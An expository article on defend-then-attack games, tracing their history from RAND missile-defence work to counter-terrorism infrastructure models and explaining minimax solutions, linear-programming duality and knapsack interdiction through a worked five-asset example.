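# Defend-then-attack games: choosing what to protect when the attacker can see the defence

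## The game and where it came from

A defend-then-attack game is a mathematical model in which a defender who cannot protect everything chooses what to protect, and an attacker then sees the defence and strikes where the damage will be greatest. Analysts in operations research (the mathematical study of planning and allocation), economics, political science and computer science have applied the model to missile defence, counter-terrorism and the security of power grids, pipelines and subways. In all these settings, protecting one place can send the attacker to another, so the defender cannot judge the value of protecting a place without working out where the attacker would strike instead.

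### Order of play

The defender commits to a defence, the attacker inspects it and strikes, and the two sides count the loss. An *asset* is anything the defender can protect and the attacker can strike, such as a station or a city, and its *value* is the loss the defender suffers if a strike on it succeeds. Suppose there are five assets, A, B, C, D and E, with values 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1, and the defender can protect two. If the defender protects A and C, the attacker sees this and strikes B, the most valuable unprotected asset, for a loss of 8. If the defender protects B and C instead, the attacker strikes A and the loss is 10.

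Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses*, give a compact version set in a subway. A city has M stations and m teams to guard them, with m smaller than M. The attacker has b teams to send against b different stations. Write v_k for the value of station k, let x_k be 1 if the city guards that station and 0 if not, and let y_k be 1 if the attacker strikes it and 0 if not. In lightly simplified notation, the city's problem is

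min over x of [ max over y of Σ v_k (1 − x_k) y_k ].

A station adds its value to the sum only if it is attacked and unguarded. The two operations are nested because the city picks x first, expecting the attacker to choose the y that makes the sum largest for that x.

With b set to one, this is the simplest form of the game, and it makes five assumptions. Both sides know the same list of assets and agree on what each is worth. The defender has a fixed number of protections, each of which can be used on any asset, and the attacker has one strike. Protection is *complete*, meaning that a strike on a protected asset gains the attacker nothing.

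Some of these assumptions are easy to loosen. If protecting A costs 3 and protecting any other asset costs 2, a budget replaces the limit on the number of assets, and a defender with 4 to spend must choose between A alone and two of the others. Dropping complete protection changes the problem more. With *partial protection*, the defender chooses how much to lower the chance of a successful strike but cannot reduce it to zero. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, assumes that no finite spending makes an asset perfectly safe, which fits most real buildings better than assuming that a protected subway station is invulnerable.

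When the attacker and defender agree on the value of each target, the game is *zero-sum*, meaning that what one side gains the other loses. Bier doubts that this holds for terrorism. The attacker may care a great deal about propaganda value or the difficulty of mounting the attack, while the defender hardly cares about either. A landmark such as the Statue of Liberty may therefore be a more attractive target than the loss of life and money alone would suggest.

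In a *Stackelberg game*, one side, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment and responds. Here the defender leads. (Brown and his co-authors also study games in which the attacker leads and the follower is an operator who reroutes power or oil around the damage.) The follower's *best response* is the choice with the highest payoff for the follower, given what the leader has done; in the example it was the strike on B. A defender who can foresee best responses can solve the game by *backward induction*, working from the last move to the first. Two protections and five assets allow ten defences. For each one, the defender finds the attacker's best response and notes the resulting loss. This is the defence's *guaranteed loss*, the largest loss the attacker can inflict on it. For the defence of A and C it is 8. The *minimax plan* is the defence with the smallest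 guaranteed loss.

### Attackers and storms

This problem differs from protection against weather and accidents because the attacker can see the defence before choosing a target. Suppose a storm will hit one of the five assets, each with a chance of one in five. The average loss is 28 divided by 5, or 5.6. Protecting B alone lowers the average to 4 and doesn't make the storm more likely to hit A. Against the attacker, protecting B alone achieves nothing, because the attacker would strike A anyway, for a loss of 10. Protecting A alone reduces the loss only from 10 to 8, because the attacker strikes B instead.

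Engineers' usual reliability methods suit random events such as storms. Analysts may judge a power grid robust if no single failure can cripple it, or if the combinations of failures that would do so are improbable enough. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, call random failure "a poor paradigm" for a world with intelligent adversaries. Their earlier tutorial explains why with the example of a lone attacker with a high-powered rifle, who could gravely damage a whole grid by shooting at components in a few key substations. Those components may be highly reliable, so a study of random breakdowns would overlook them.

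Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticise analysts who estimate the probability of each kind of attack much as they would estimate the probability of an earthquake. If experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who reads the ranking always chooses the middle one, the ranking will be wrong however good the experts are. If the attacker instead chooses whichever attack the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed, any ranking will prove correct, even one drawn at random. Few real attackers would follow either rule mechanically, but the examples show that the probability of an attack, unlike that of an earthquake, can depend on the defender's own analysis.

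Whether the threat is chance or an adversary also changes how a defender should spend. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved both problems with the same linear model of what resources achieve. The best policy against chance concentrates resources on the sites where they have the most effect, while the best policy against an adversary spreads them to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion. Many governments face both threats at once, and Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, model a defender who must split one budget between them. They found that when the defender spends more, the attacker may reduce its effort because attacking is less worthwhile, or increase it to make up for the lower chance of success.

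### From RAND to counter-terrorism

The idea of leader and follower goes back to the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in the 1930s analysed markets in which one firm fixes its output and a rival, having seen it, fixes its own. The military problem has its own line of descent. Danskin (1967), in *The Theory of Max-Min and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems*, recalled first meeting it about 1951 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. One side allocates anti-missile defences to various cities. The other side observes the allocation and then allocates its missiles. Danskin wrote F(x, y) for the total value left in the cities after attack y on defence x, and the defender's task was to find

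max over x of [ min over y of F(x, y) ].

If we count what survives instead of what is lost, the minimum and maximum swap places and nothing else changes. The five assets are worth 28 in total, so a loss of 8 leaves 20, and the minimax plan is the defence that leaves the most value in the worst case.

Danskin was thinking of forces too large to conceal, such as Minuteman and Polaris, the American land-based and submarine-based missiles. In a journal article, Danskin gave the example of defences that one side must build "in concrete" long before a battle, and that the other side attacks knowing exactly what they are.

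Danskin added that such problems are not games in the usual sense. A toy example that Danskin had solved, and that Pearsall (1971) reworked in *A LaGrange Multiplier Method for Certain Constrained Min-Max Problems*, helps to explain why. One player sets the tilt of a seesaw and wants the other to sit as low as possible. The other, who wants to sit as high as possible, sees the tilt and then sits anywhere except over the pivot. Any tilt would raise one end for the second player to sit on, so the first player's best choice is to leave the plank level. But once the second player has sat down, at either end, the first would like to tip that end to the ground. Ordinary game theory looks for a pair of choices that neither player would want to change on learning the other's. The seesaw has no such pair, and neither does the example of five assets and two protections, because whichever unprotected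 asset the attacker strikes, the defender will wish afterwards to have protected that one.

Owen (1969), in *Minimization of Fatalities in a Nuclear Attack Model*, modelled a nuclear war with the same order of play. The defender first deploys shelters and anti-missile missiles within a budget. The attacker, with a given number of missiles, then decides how to aim them, and the payoff is the number of deaths. Owen's solution follows what he called the no-soft-spot rule, which is roughly that a good defence leaves no place much more rewarding to hit than the rest. In 1971 Pearsall, writing for the US Office of Civil Defense, described allocating shelters and interceptors among cities, against an enemy with "a full view of the defense allocation", as probably the most common defence application of this mathematics. *Optimal Defensive Missile Allocation* restricted defence levels to discrete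 steps and assumed that the attacker knows the defence levels and the defender knows how many missiles the attacker has.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, researchers returned to the model and applied it to other assets. Brown and his colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School in California used it to study civilian infrastructure. In one example, they place detectors for chemical, biological or radioactive material in the Washington subway. As in Danskin's model, the defender moves first and the attacker sees the defence, but the loss is measured as the time the material spreads before reaching a detector. With three detectors, the best stations are Dupont Circle, L'Enfant Plaza and Rosslyn. An attacker who saw them there would choose Glenmont, at the end of a line, and the material would spread for 31 minutes before reaching a detector.

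Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), at the same school, returned to Danskin's original subject in *A Two-Sided Optimization for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*. Their planning model, JOINT DEFENDER, positions ships and land batteries that carry interceptors. They compared it with three planning tools that American forces already had and found that none accounted for how an enemy might change plans after seeing the interceptors in place.

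Vicki Bier, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, started from an objection to existing models, which generally had defenders put everything into the few assets that seemed most vulnerable or most valuable. No government unsure of its enemy's aims would do that. The 2005 report describes Bier's joint work with two economists, published in full as *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007). The background to the work was a dispute over federal funds for terrorism preparedness, of which Congress had guaranteed every American state 0.75 percent, whatever its risk. Bier argued that spending too much on low-risk places wastes money and can also deflect an attack towards targets whose loss would be worse.

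The political scientist Robert Powell brought the model to his field in the same year. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell 2007) starts with sites that do not affect one another, then takes up three harder cases: measures such as border defence that protect every site at once, threats that are partly deliberate and partly natural, and a defender unsure which targets the terrorists prefer.

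### Seeing the defence and knowing the payoffs

The simplest game assumes both perfect and complete information, which are easy to confuse. *Game Theory in Defence Applications* defines a sequential game as having *perfect information* when every player can observe every move that earlier players made. The defender makes the only earlier move here, so perfect information amounts to *full observation*, the assumption that the attacker sees the actual defence before striking. *Complete information* is knowledge of the payoffs, so each side knows what the other values and how likely a strike is to succeed. Zhuang and Bier follow the usual practice and make this common knowledge, so that each side also knows that the other knows it.

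*An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes how to solve a defend-then-attack game by backward induction. The defender works out the attacker's best attack against each possible defence, then chooses the defence that does best against those attacks. Standard backward induction needs complete information, because a defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs and probabilities can't predict the attacks.

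Modellers can assume that the attacker sees the defence without assuming that both sides share all other information, or the reverse. Bier lets the attacker observe the defence perfectly but gives the defender only a probability distribution over what the attacker wants. In Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007), the defender allocates first and has private knowledge of how vulnerable the sites are. Brown and his co-authors state the two assumptions separately in JOINT DEFENDER. In their basic model, the attacker sees where the interceptors are, and both sides know the target values, launch sites and weapons. Variants then restrict what either side can learn, to measure the value of secrecy.

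If the attacker cannot see the defender's move, the game is equivalent to one in which both sides move at once, even though the defender moves first. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* applies this well-known result to a defender whose choice is hidden. Zhuang and Bier likewise treat a game as simultaneous whenever neither side knows the other's decision when making its own, even if the decisions are months apart.

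If the attacker cannot see the defence, the defender also has a reason to choose at random. Under *randomised protection*, the defender sets probabilities and draws the placement from them. An asset's *coverage probability* is its chance of being protected. If a single guard goes to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4, those are the coverage probabilities of A and B, and the other three assets have zero. Randomising does not help against an attacker who sees where the guard went. Pearsall made the same point about missile defence, where the side that moves first cannot keep its choice random from the enemy's point of view.

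Most published work keeps both assumptions. In *A review of attacker-defender games*, Hunt and Zhuang (2024) reviewed 127 journal articles from the preceding 15 years and found that most assume complete information and players who are perfectly rational and indifferent to risk. *A Review of Attacker–Defender Games and Cyber Security* (2024) reports that most of the literature also assumes the second mover sees the first mover's decision perfectly, which Brown and his colleagues defend as a prudent assumption for the defender.

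## Working out the best strike and the best protection

### One strike and equal costs

Backward induction begins with the attacker, who in the simplest game strikes the most valuable unprotected asset. If the defender can protect any k assets at the same cost, the best defence covers the k most valuable, and the loss is the value of the next most valuable asset. With two protections in the five-asset example, the defender covers A and B and loses C, worth 6. Of the other nine possible defences, six leave A open and lose 10, and three cover A but not B and lose 8.

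An exchange argument proves the rule for any list of assets. Any defence that differs from the top k leaves open some asset i from the top k and protects some asset j outside it, where i is worth at least as much as j. If the defender moves the protection from j to i, the attacker can no longer strike i but can now strike j, which is worth no more, so the attacker's best strike does not improve. Each such move brings the defence one asset closer to the top k without raising the loss. For instance, a defender who starts by protecting C and D can move a protection from D to A, which cuts the loss from 10 to 8, and then from C to B, which cuts it to 6. Since any defence can be turned into the top k this way, no defence can beat the top k, though others may tie with it when some assets have equal values.

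In the example, the loss is 10 with no protection, and one to five protections reduce it to 8, 6, 3, 1 and 0. Successive protections therefore save 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1. The savings don't always shrink, even though the defender covers the most valuable assets first, because each protection saves only the difference in value between the asset it covers and the next most valuable one. Protecting C saves more than protecting A because the drop in value from C to D is larger than the drop from A to B. If A and B were both worth 10, the first protection would save nothing, and the defender would benefit only after adding the second.

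This matters to anyone who sets a security budget one step at a time. Suppose each protection costs as much as 2.2 units of loss. One protection saves 2 units, so it isn't worth buying alone. Two save 4 and cost 4.4, which is worse. Three save 7 and cost 6.6, so the defender should buy three, but a planner who stopped at the first poor return would buy none. Real systems can have similar jumps. Brown and colleagues plotted the worst-case detection time in the Washington subway against the number of detectors and found a sharp break at about six. They remark that analyses of this kind often produce such breaks.

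Counting foiled attacks is also a misleading way to judge a visible defence. An attacker who sees the defence never strikes a protected asset while an open one is worth anything. After years of attacks on C, the guards at A and B will have stopped nobody, and an auditor who relies on that count will conclude that they are doing nothing. If the auditor moves A's guard to C, the next loss is 10 instead of 6. Guards would foil attacks only if the defence were hidden, because, as Brown and colleagues point out, an attacker who doesn't know where the defences are may strike a target that is practically invulnerable.

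### One strike and unequal costs

When protections differ in cost, the defender can choose a threshold t and work out the cost of keeping the loss at or below t. The defender must protect every asset worth more than t, because the attacker would otherwise strike one of them, but need not protect the others. The best defence for a given budget uses the lowest t at which the defender can afford to protect every asset worth more than t.

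As before, A costs 3 to protect and the others cost 2 each. Protecting A reduces the loss to 8. Protecting B as well reduces it to 6, for a total cost of 5, and the next reductions bring the total to 7, 9 and 11. A budget of 2 is too small to protect A, so it doesn't reduce the loss. A budget of 4 covers A and leaves 1 unspent.

Against an intelligent attacker, the defender ignores the ratio of value to cost. A comes before B, even though B offers 4 units of value for each unit of cost and A only 3⅓. The ratio does matter against the storm in the earlier comparison, where a defender with 4 to spend should protect B and C, which are worth 14 together, and leave A unprotected. The calculation is easier against the attacker, because the defender only has to sort the assets by value and add up the costs, starting with the most valuable. Against the storm, the defender has to find the most valuable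 set that fits the budget. This is the *knapsack problem*, a standard hard problem in computing.

### Several strikes

In the subway model of Brown and colleagues, the attacker has b teams and the city has m guards. The exchange argument still holds if guarding costs the same at every station. Moving a guard to a more valuable station exposes a less valuable one in its place, so the attacker's best b targets are worth no more than before. The city therefore guards the m most valuable stations and loses the next b. With two strikes on the five assets, the loss is 18, 14, 9, 4, 1 and 0 as the number of protected assets rises from zero to five.

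With unequal costs, neither this rule nor the threshold rule works. Leaving one valuable asset open may now be acceptable, because the total damage also depends on what the attacker can hit with the second strike. The defender can check every possible defence when there are five assets, but forty assets allow about a trillion. The defender therefore needs a single calculation that includes the attacker's response.

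The route goes through linear programming. A *linear program* maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints, and computers solve very large ones quickly, provided the variables may take fractional values. Fix a defence x, and write g_k = v_k(1 − x_k) for what the attacker gains at station k, in the same notation as before. The attacker chooses y to solve

max Σ g_k y_k, subject to Σ y_k ≤ b and 0 ≤ y_k ≤ 1.

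This version would let the attacker send half a team to one station and half to another, which is impossible in practice, but it doesn't help the attacker. If a plan sends fractions of teams to two stations, shifting effort from the less valuable station to the more valuable one until either has a whole team or none doesn't reduce the total gain, and it leaves fewer fractions. Repeating the shift leads to a plan of whole teams that does at least as well. Brown and colleagues give the general reason. The constraints describe a flow through a network, and their matrix is *totally unimodular*, which makes every corner of the set of feasible plans a whole-number plan. So the defender can treat the attacker's problem as a linear program without changing its answer.

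Every linear program has a companion, its *dual*, with the same optimal value and the opposite direction. Here the dual is

min bλ + Σ μ_k, subject to λ + μ_k ≥ v_k(1 − x_k) for every k, with λ and μ_k not negative.

One can read λ as a flat charge for each strike and μ_k as a surcharge at station k. The constraint requires the two together to cover whatever the attacker would gain at k. The attacker's total gain therefore cannot exceed the flat charge for b strikes plus all the surcharges, and the smallest such total equals the attacker's maximum gain. If the defender protects nothing and the attacker has two strikes, a flat charge of 8 and a surcharge of 2 at A satisfy the constraint, and their total is 2 × 8 + 2 = 18, the combined value of A and B.

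Once the attacker's maximisation has become a minimisation, the defender can carry it out together with the choice of x:

min bλ + Σ μ_k over x, λ and μ, subject to the constraints above, the budget, and x_k equal to 0 or 1.

The nested problem is now an ordinary *mixed-integer linear program*, in which some variables must be whole numbers and the rest may be fractional. Commercial software routinely solves these. Brown and his co-authors state that this conversion works for the subway and invite the reader to work out the details. It would also work if a guard removed only a fixed part of a station's value, since the right-hand side of the constraint would still be linear in x.

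Robust optimisation uses the same dual, although it involves no attacker. Planners look for a choice that holds up under the worst case within some set of possibilities. In *Benchmarking Problems for Robust Discrete Optimization*, Goerigk and Khosravi (2022) describe a common version called *budgeted uncertainty*, in which any cost may rise above its normal level but only a limited number can rise fully at once. A planner guarding against at most two such rises is in the same position as a defender who expects two strikes. *Exact Methods for Solving k-Delete Recoverable Robust 0-1 Problems Under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the worst-case problem with this dual, again relying on total unimodularity and equal optimal values.

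### Solving it by hand

For small problems there is an even simpler method, which also helps explain the answers. If the flat charge λ is fixed, the surcharge at each open asset is the amount by which its value exceeds λ, or zero if it doesn't. Protected assets need no surcharge. The defender then spends the budget to remove as much excess as possible, which is a single knapsack problem. Weninger (2026), in *A simple (2+ε)-approximation for knapsack interdiction*, shows for a broader class of games that only a short list of λ values needs to be checked. For the subway model, these are zero and the assets' values, so n assets require at most n + 1 knapsack problems.

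With two strikes and a budget of 4, the five-asset example works out as follows.

| Flat charge λ | Charge for two strikes | Best use of a budget of 4 | Excess left open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | B and C | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 2 | B and C | 11 | 13 |
| 3 | 6 | B and C | 7 | 13 |
| 6 | 12 | A | 2 | 14 |
| 8 | 16 | A | 0 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | any | 0 | 20 |

The smallest total, 13, is the guaranteed loss of the best defence, which protects B and C and leaves the attacker to strike A and the minor target D. The row for λ = 3 shows why this is better than protecting A. The excess above 3 is 7 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C, so protecting B and C removes 8, compared with 7 for A. Protecting A instead would leave B and C open, for a loss of 14.

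With a single strike, the method reduces to the threshold rule: the defender sets λ to the loss, allows no surcharges, and protects every asset above λ. With more strikes, the defender may leave an asset above λ open by adding a surcharge equal to its excess over λ.

### Why a ranked list fails

The best defences for a range of budgets look like this.

| Budget | Best defence against one strike | Loss | Best defence against two strikes | Loss |
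|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | nothing helps | 10 | B | 16 |
| 3 | A | 8 | A | 14 |
| 4 | A | 8 | B and C | 13 |
| 5 | A and B | 6 | A and B | 9 |
| 7 | A, B and C | 3 | A, B and C | 4 |
| 9 | A, B, C and D | 1 | A, B, C and D | 1 |
| 11 | all five | 0 | all five | 0 |

Against one strike, a richer defender protects everything a poorer one would, and more. But against two strikes, the best protection includes A at a budget of 3, leaves it out at 4 and includes it again at 5.

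Security planners often work from ranked lists, but no ranking of the five assets gives the best protection for both a budget of 3 and a budget of 4. Suppose a planner goes down a list and buys each item that the remaining money covers. If A is at the top, a planner with a budget of 4 buys only A, and the loss is 14 when it could have been 13. If any other asset is at the top, a planner with a budget of 3 buys only that asset, and the loss is at least 16 when it could have been 14.

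Brown and colleagues call this the "fundamental flaw" of the prioritised list, which they describe as the usual military approach. US Army doctrine ranks "defended assets" by how essential each one is, how exposed, how hard to restore and how likely to be attacked. Analysts pass the list up to policy makers, who settle the budget afterwards, so the list would need to be right for every budget. Brown and colleagues' examples involve assets that affect one another, such as two bomb-disposal stations that share the work of covering a town. The list fails even for the five assets, which have no such links.

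A ranking fails only when costs are unequal and the attacker has several strikes. If all protections cost the same and every strike takes one team, a list in order of value is right for any number of strikes. If the attacker has one strike, the same list is right for any costs, as long as the planner stops when the next item is too expensive. In this example the penalty for using a ranking is modest, between 1 and 2 units of loss if the list begins with A or B. A planner who already knows the budget can avoid the penalty by solving the problem for that budget instead.

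The number of strikes is harder to know. With a budget of 4, a defender who prepares for one strike protects A, and loses 14 instead of 13 if two come. A defender who prepares for two strikes protects B and C, and loses 10 instead of 8 if only one comes. Brown and colleagues recommend solving the model over a range of assumed attack strengths and using the results "along with some common sense".

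### When strikes also differ in cost

So far, one team has been enough to strike any target. Suppose instead that A takes two teams and the others take one each, that the attacker has two teams, and that all protections again cost the same. With no defence, the attacker strikes B and C rather than A, for a loss of 14. A defender with one protection therefore saves nothing by giving it to A, the most valuable asset. The defender should protect B, and the attacker's best response is then to send both teams to A, for a loss of 10. The top-k rule fails here, even with equal protection costs, because an asset's attractiveness to the attacker now depends on how many teams it takes to strike as well as on its value.

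The attacker's problem is now a knapsack problem, and replacing it with a linear program is no longer exact. After the defender protects B, the fractional version lets the attacker send one team to C and use the other to do half the damage at A, for a total loss of 6 + 5 = 11. The largest loss a real attack can cause is 10. According to Brown and colleagues, an analyst can then either accept divisible attack effort as an approximation, which they think is unrealistic for their applications, or use special solution techniques.

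Researchers call this game *knapsack interdiction*, or the bilevel knapsack problem with interdiction constraints. In the usual description, one player forbids certain items, within a budget, and another fills a knapsack with the most valuable selection of the remaining items that fits. Forbidding an item corresponds to protecting an asset, and the knapsack's capacity to the attacker's resources.

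A proposed defence plan is hard to check, unlike a proposed solution to a problem in the class NP. Confirming that a plan keeps the loss below 100 means showing that no attack within the attacker's budget reaches 100, which is itself a hard problem. In *A Study on the Computational Complexity of the Bilevel Knapsack Problem*, Caprara, Carvalho and colleagues (2014) proved that deciding whether such a plan exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes whose first level is NP. This means that it is as hard as any problem of the form "is there a choice for one side such that every reply by the other fails?"

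The problem is no easier when every item costs the same to protect. Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy*, proved the same result when the first player is limited only in how many items they may remove. They translate a logic question into a game. The question is whether one group of true-or-false variables can be set so that no setting of a second group makes a given formula true. The first player's removals represent the settings of the first group. Item values and weights are long decimal numbers whose digits keep track of variables and clauses, arranged so that the second player can reach a target value only by making the formula true.

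These proofs rule out the trick that worked for the subway. No ordinary integer program of reasonable size can express the game unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few theorists expect (Weninger and Fukasawa, 2023, *A fast combinatorial algorithm for the bilevel knapsack problem with interdiction constraints*). But the proofs concern the worst cases, and most cases are much easier. Weninger and Fukasawa call the problem perhaps one of the "easiest" at its level of the hierarchy. The first solver, in 2011, handled up to 15 items, and by 2018 a method by Della Croce and Scatamacchia could handle up to 500.

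Weninger and Fukasawa's own exact method searches through partial defences and abandons any that cannot lead to a better result than the best found so far. To tell quickly how low the loss could go from a given partial defence, they use a game with different rules. The players go through the remaining assets one at a time. The defender decides whether to protect the next asset, and the attacker immediately decides whether to strike it. The attacker must commit effort without seeing the later protections, while the defender can react to what the attacker has already spent, so the loss in this game can never exceed the loss in the real one. A computer can work out this loss by tabulating the results for every remaining budget and capacity.

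The two losses coincided in 85 percent of the test problems. On one set of 50 problems in which value rises closely with weight, the Della Croce and Scatamacchia method solved 41 within an hour each, taking about 690 seconds on average. The new method solved all 50, in under half a second on average. It also solved 74 percent of the previously unsolved problems in the literature. But it solved only 42 of 50 problems in which every item's value equals its weight, so that every target gives the attacker the same value per unit of effort.

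Weninger's 2026 paper gives a faster but approximate method. It again uses the fractional attacker and the flat charge, which now applies to each unit of attack effort, and solves one knapsack problem for each candidate charge. If the attacker has enough effort to strike any single target, the fractional attacker gains at most twice what a real one could. A defence that is best against the fractional attacker therefore allows at most twice the smallest possible loss. Rounding the numbers to save time adds a margin ε that the user chooses.

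The factor of two is a risk in principle. Suppose an attacker has 20 units of effort. One asset is worth 19 and takes 20 units to strike, while two others are worth 11 each and take 11 units each. The defender can protect either the large asset or both small ones. Protecting the large one is better, because the attacker then has enough effort to strike only one small asset, and the loss is 11. But a fractional attacker could strike one small asset fully and 9/11 of the other, for a loss of 20, so the method protects the two small assets and loses 19.

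Such cases are rare in the standard test problems. Weninger used 1,274 of these, with between 10 and 500 items each. With ε set to 1, the method found the best defence in about two thirds of them, and its average loss was within 0.4 percent of the smallest possible. On the worst problem, the loss was one and a half times the smallest possible. On average, the method ran about 22 times as fast as the exact solver. Where value equals weight, the exact solver failed to finish 16 of 100 problems within an hour. With ε set to 0.1, the approximate method took at most 31 milliseconds on any of the 100, matched the exact answer on the 84 the solver finished, and came within 0.3 percent of the smallest possible loss on the other 16.

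## What the assumption of a fully informed attacker guarantees

### The assumption and the case for it

Brown and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School assume that the attacker sees the defences, has a perfect model of how the defender will run the system even after an attack, and uses limited resources to do as much damage as possible. They do not believe that terrorists know everything about their targets, but they call these assumptions "strong but prudent" because the defender can do no worse if the attacker has a poorer model or bungles the plan.

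Brown and colleagues support the idea that attackers could be so well informed partly with a training manual that police found in 2000 while searching a house in Manchester. According to the manual, anyone can gather at least 80 percent of the information about an enemy from public sources, openly and legally. Brown and colleagues read this as 80 percent of what someone would need to plan a highly disruptive attack on an infrastructure system, which is a much stronger claim. The manual is also weaker evidence than it first appears because, although American officials attributed it to al-Qaeda, its author probably belonged to one of two Egyptian militant groups, and the enemies it names are the rulers of Arab countries.

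Brown and colleagues' own exercises are better evidence. They formed "red teams" of military officers studying at the school, gave each team a hypothetical but realistic scenario, and allowed it only public sources. With faculty guidance, the team gathered data, built a model and worked out the most damaging attack. One team found a plan of Saudi Arabia's crude-oil pipelines, with all the capacities, through a simple internet search. Another used passenger-revenue figures from the internet to work out which airports an attacker would close to hurt a large American airline. By 2006 the school had about 70 such case studies, and Brown and colleagues concluded that public sources often supply everything an attacker would need.

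The public sources had gaps. The team that studied a terminal at Los Angeles International Airport could only make educated guesses about what new screening devices would cost and how well they would detect an intruder. Brown and colleagues therefore trusted the comparisons between security plans but not the absolute figures. The teams were also made up of trained officers with expert supervisors, so the exercises show how much information is available, but not whether real attackers would use it equally well.

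Brown and colleagues also argue that civilian security planners should prepare for what is possible instead of relying on subjective judgements of what is likely. Unlike military planners, who have long experience in judging which course of action an enemy will choose, civilian planners have very little. This argument does not depend on how capable attackers are.

### Why a less informed attacker can do no worse

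Let L(x, y) be the defender's loss when defence x meets strike y. For a given defence x and any strike y that the attacker might make,

L(x, y) ≤ max over y′ of L(x, y′),

because no number in a list is greater than the largest number in it. The right-hand side is the guaranteed loss of x. If the attacker chooses at random, the expected loss is an average of numbers that are all at or below this maximum, so it cannot exceed the maximum either.

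The proof does not depend on what the attacker knows or wants. Suppose the defender of the five assets has protected A and B, which guarantees a loss of at most 6 from one strike. An attacker with out-of-date information may believe that A is unprotected, strike it and do no damage. An attacker who wants D for its symbolic value causes a loss of 3. An attacker who picks one of the five at random causes an average loss of 2. Only a strike on C causes a loss of 6. A fully informed attacker who wants to do the most damage will strike C, so the defender cannot guarantee a loss below 6 without knowing more about the attacker.

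A bound worked out for a strong attacker also holds for a weaker one, because adding possible strikes can raise the maximum loss but never lower it. Brown and colleagues note that in JOINT DEFENDER, their missile-defence model, the actual outcome will be no worse than the predicted one if the attacker chooses badly or has fewer options than the defender assumed. The bound also holds if the defender hides the protection, which may reduce the loss well below it.

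The guarantee fails if the analyst underestimates the damage from the worst attack. An analyst who searches for attacks with a rule of thumb, such as striking the best-connected points of a network, may miss the worst one. Brown and colleagues warn that a defender who relies on such a search risks meeting "an aggressor who is smarter than our heuristic". Overestimating the damage is safer. For example, a model might let the attacker split a team between two targets when a real attacker cannot. The modelled loss is then at least as large as the real one, so it is still a valid upper bound, though it may be loose.

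### A safe plan that is not the best plan

A defence with the lowest guaranteed maximum loss can be a poor choice against the actual attacker. Suppose the defender can protect any two targets, and the minimax plan protects A and B. If the attacker cannot reach A or B, the attacker strikes C and the loss is 6, the guaranteed maximum. The defender would have lost only 1 by protecting C and D instead.

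A defender who protects C and D, believing that the attacker cannot reach A or B, loses 1 if the belief is right and 10 if it is wrong. If the belief is right with probability p, the average loss is 10 − 9p. Protecting A and C leads to a loss of 3 or 8, which averages 8 − 5p. Protecting A and B, the minimax plan, leads to a loss of 6 either way. The minimax plan therefore has the lowest average loss when p is below 0.4, protecting A and C does when p is between 0.4 and 0.5, and protecting C and D does when p is above 0.5. A defender with good intelligence about the attacker's reach could do better on average than the minimax plan.

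Without such intelligence, the defender has no value for p, but minimising the worst loss is still not the only reasonable aim. In *Optimizing Sensor Allocation against Attackers with Uncertain Intentions* (2023), a defender places sensors without knowing which of several possible aims the attacker has, and minimises the worst *regret*, which is the loss suffered minus the smallest loss the defender could have achieved by knowing the attacker's type. In the example, protecting A and B gives a regret of 0 if the attacker can reach everything and 5 if the attacker cannot reach A or B. Protecting C and D gives 4 and 0. Protecting A and C gives 2 in both cases, so a defender minimising the worst regret would protect A and C, and would accept a worst loss of 8 instead of 6.

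### More strikes than the defender planned for

The guarantee covers only the strikes on the analyst's list, so it can fail if the attacker has more means than the analyst supposed. In the earlier example with unequal costs, A costs 3 to protect, the others cost 2 each, and the budget is 4. The two defences worth considering lead to the following losses.

| Defence | One strike | Two strikes | Three strikes | Four or more |
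|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 14 | 17 | 18 |
| B and C | 10 | 13 | 14 | 14 |

In the earlier comparison, mistaking two strikes for one, or one for two, added only 1 or 2 to the loss. But a defender who protects A against one strike is guaranteed to lose no more than 8, and a second strike would push the loss above that. A defender who protects B and C against two strikes is guaranteed to lose no more than 13, even if only one comes. So a defender who underestimates the attacker can lose the guarantee, while one who overestimates the attacker keeps it but may choose a less suitable defence.

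In missile defence the error can do much more damage. *Robustness of Preallocated Preferential Defense with Assumed Attack Size* (Bracken, Falk and Tai, 1986) returns to a game that Ralph Strauch solved at RAND in 1967. In one case, the defender has 1,000 equally valuable targets and 3,000 interceptors. Each interceptor stops one missile, and a target falls if the missiles aimed at it outnumber its interceptors. The attacker does not see how many interceptors each target has, but knows what size of attack the defender expects and can work out the probabilities from that.

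A defender who expects 3,000 missiles or fewer should give each target between zero and six interceptors, with all seven numbers equally likely. But an attacker with 7,000 missiles can then send seven to every target and destroy all 1,000. A defender who had planned for 7,000 would have saved about 231 targets on average. Planning for too large an attack also reduces the number of targets saved. A defender who expects 6,000 missiles leaves half the targets with no interceptors to defend the others more heavily. Against only 1,000 missiles, this plan saves less than 60 percent as many targets as the right plan would.

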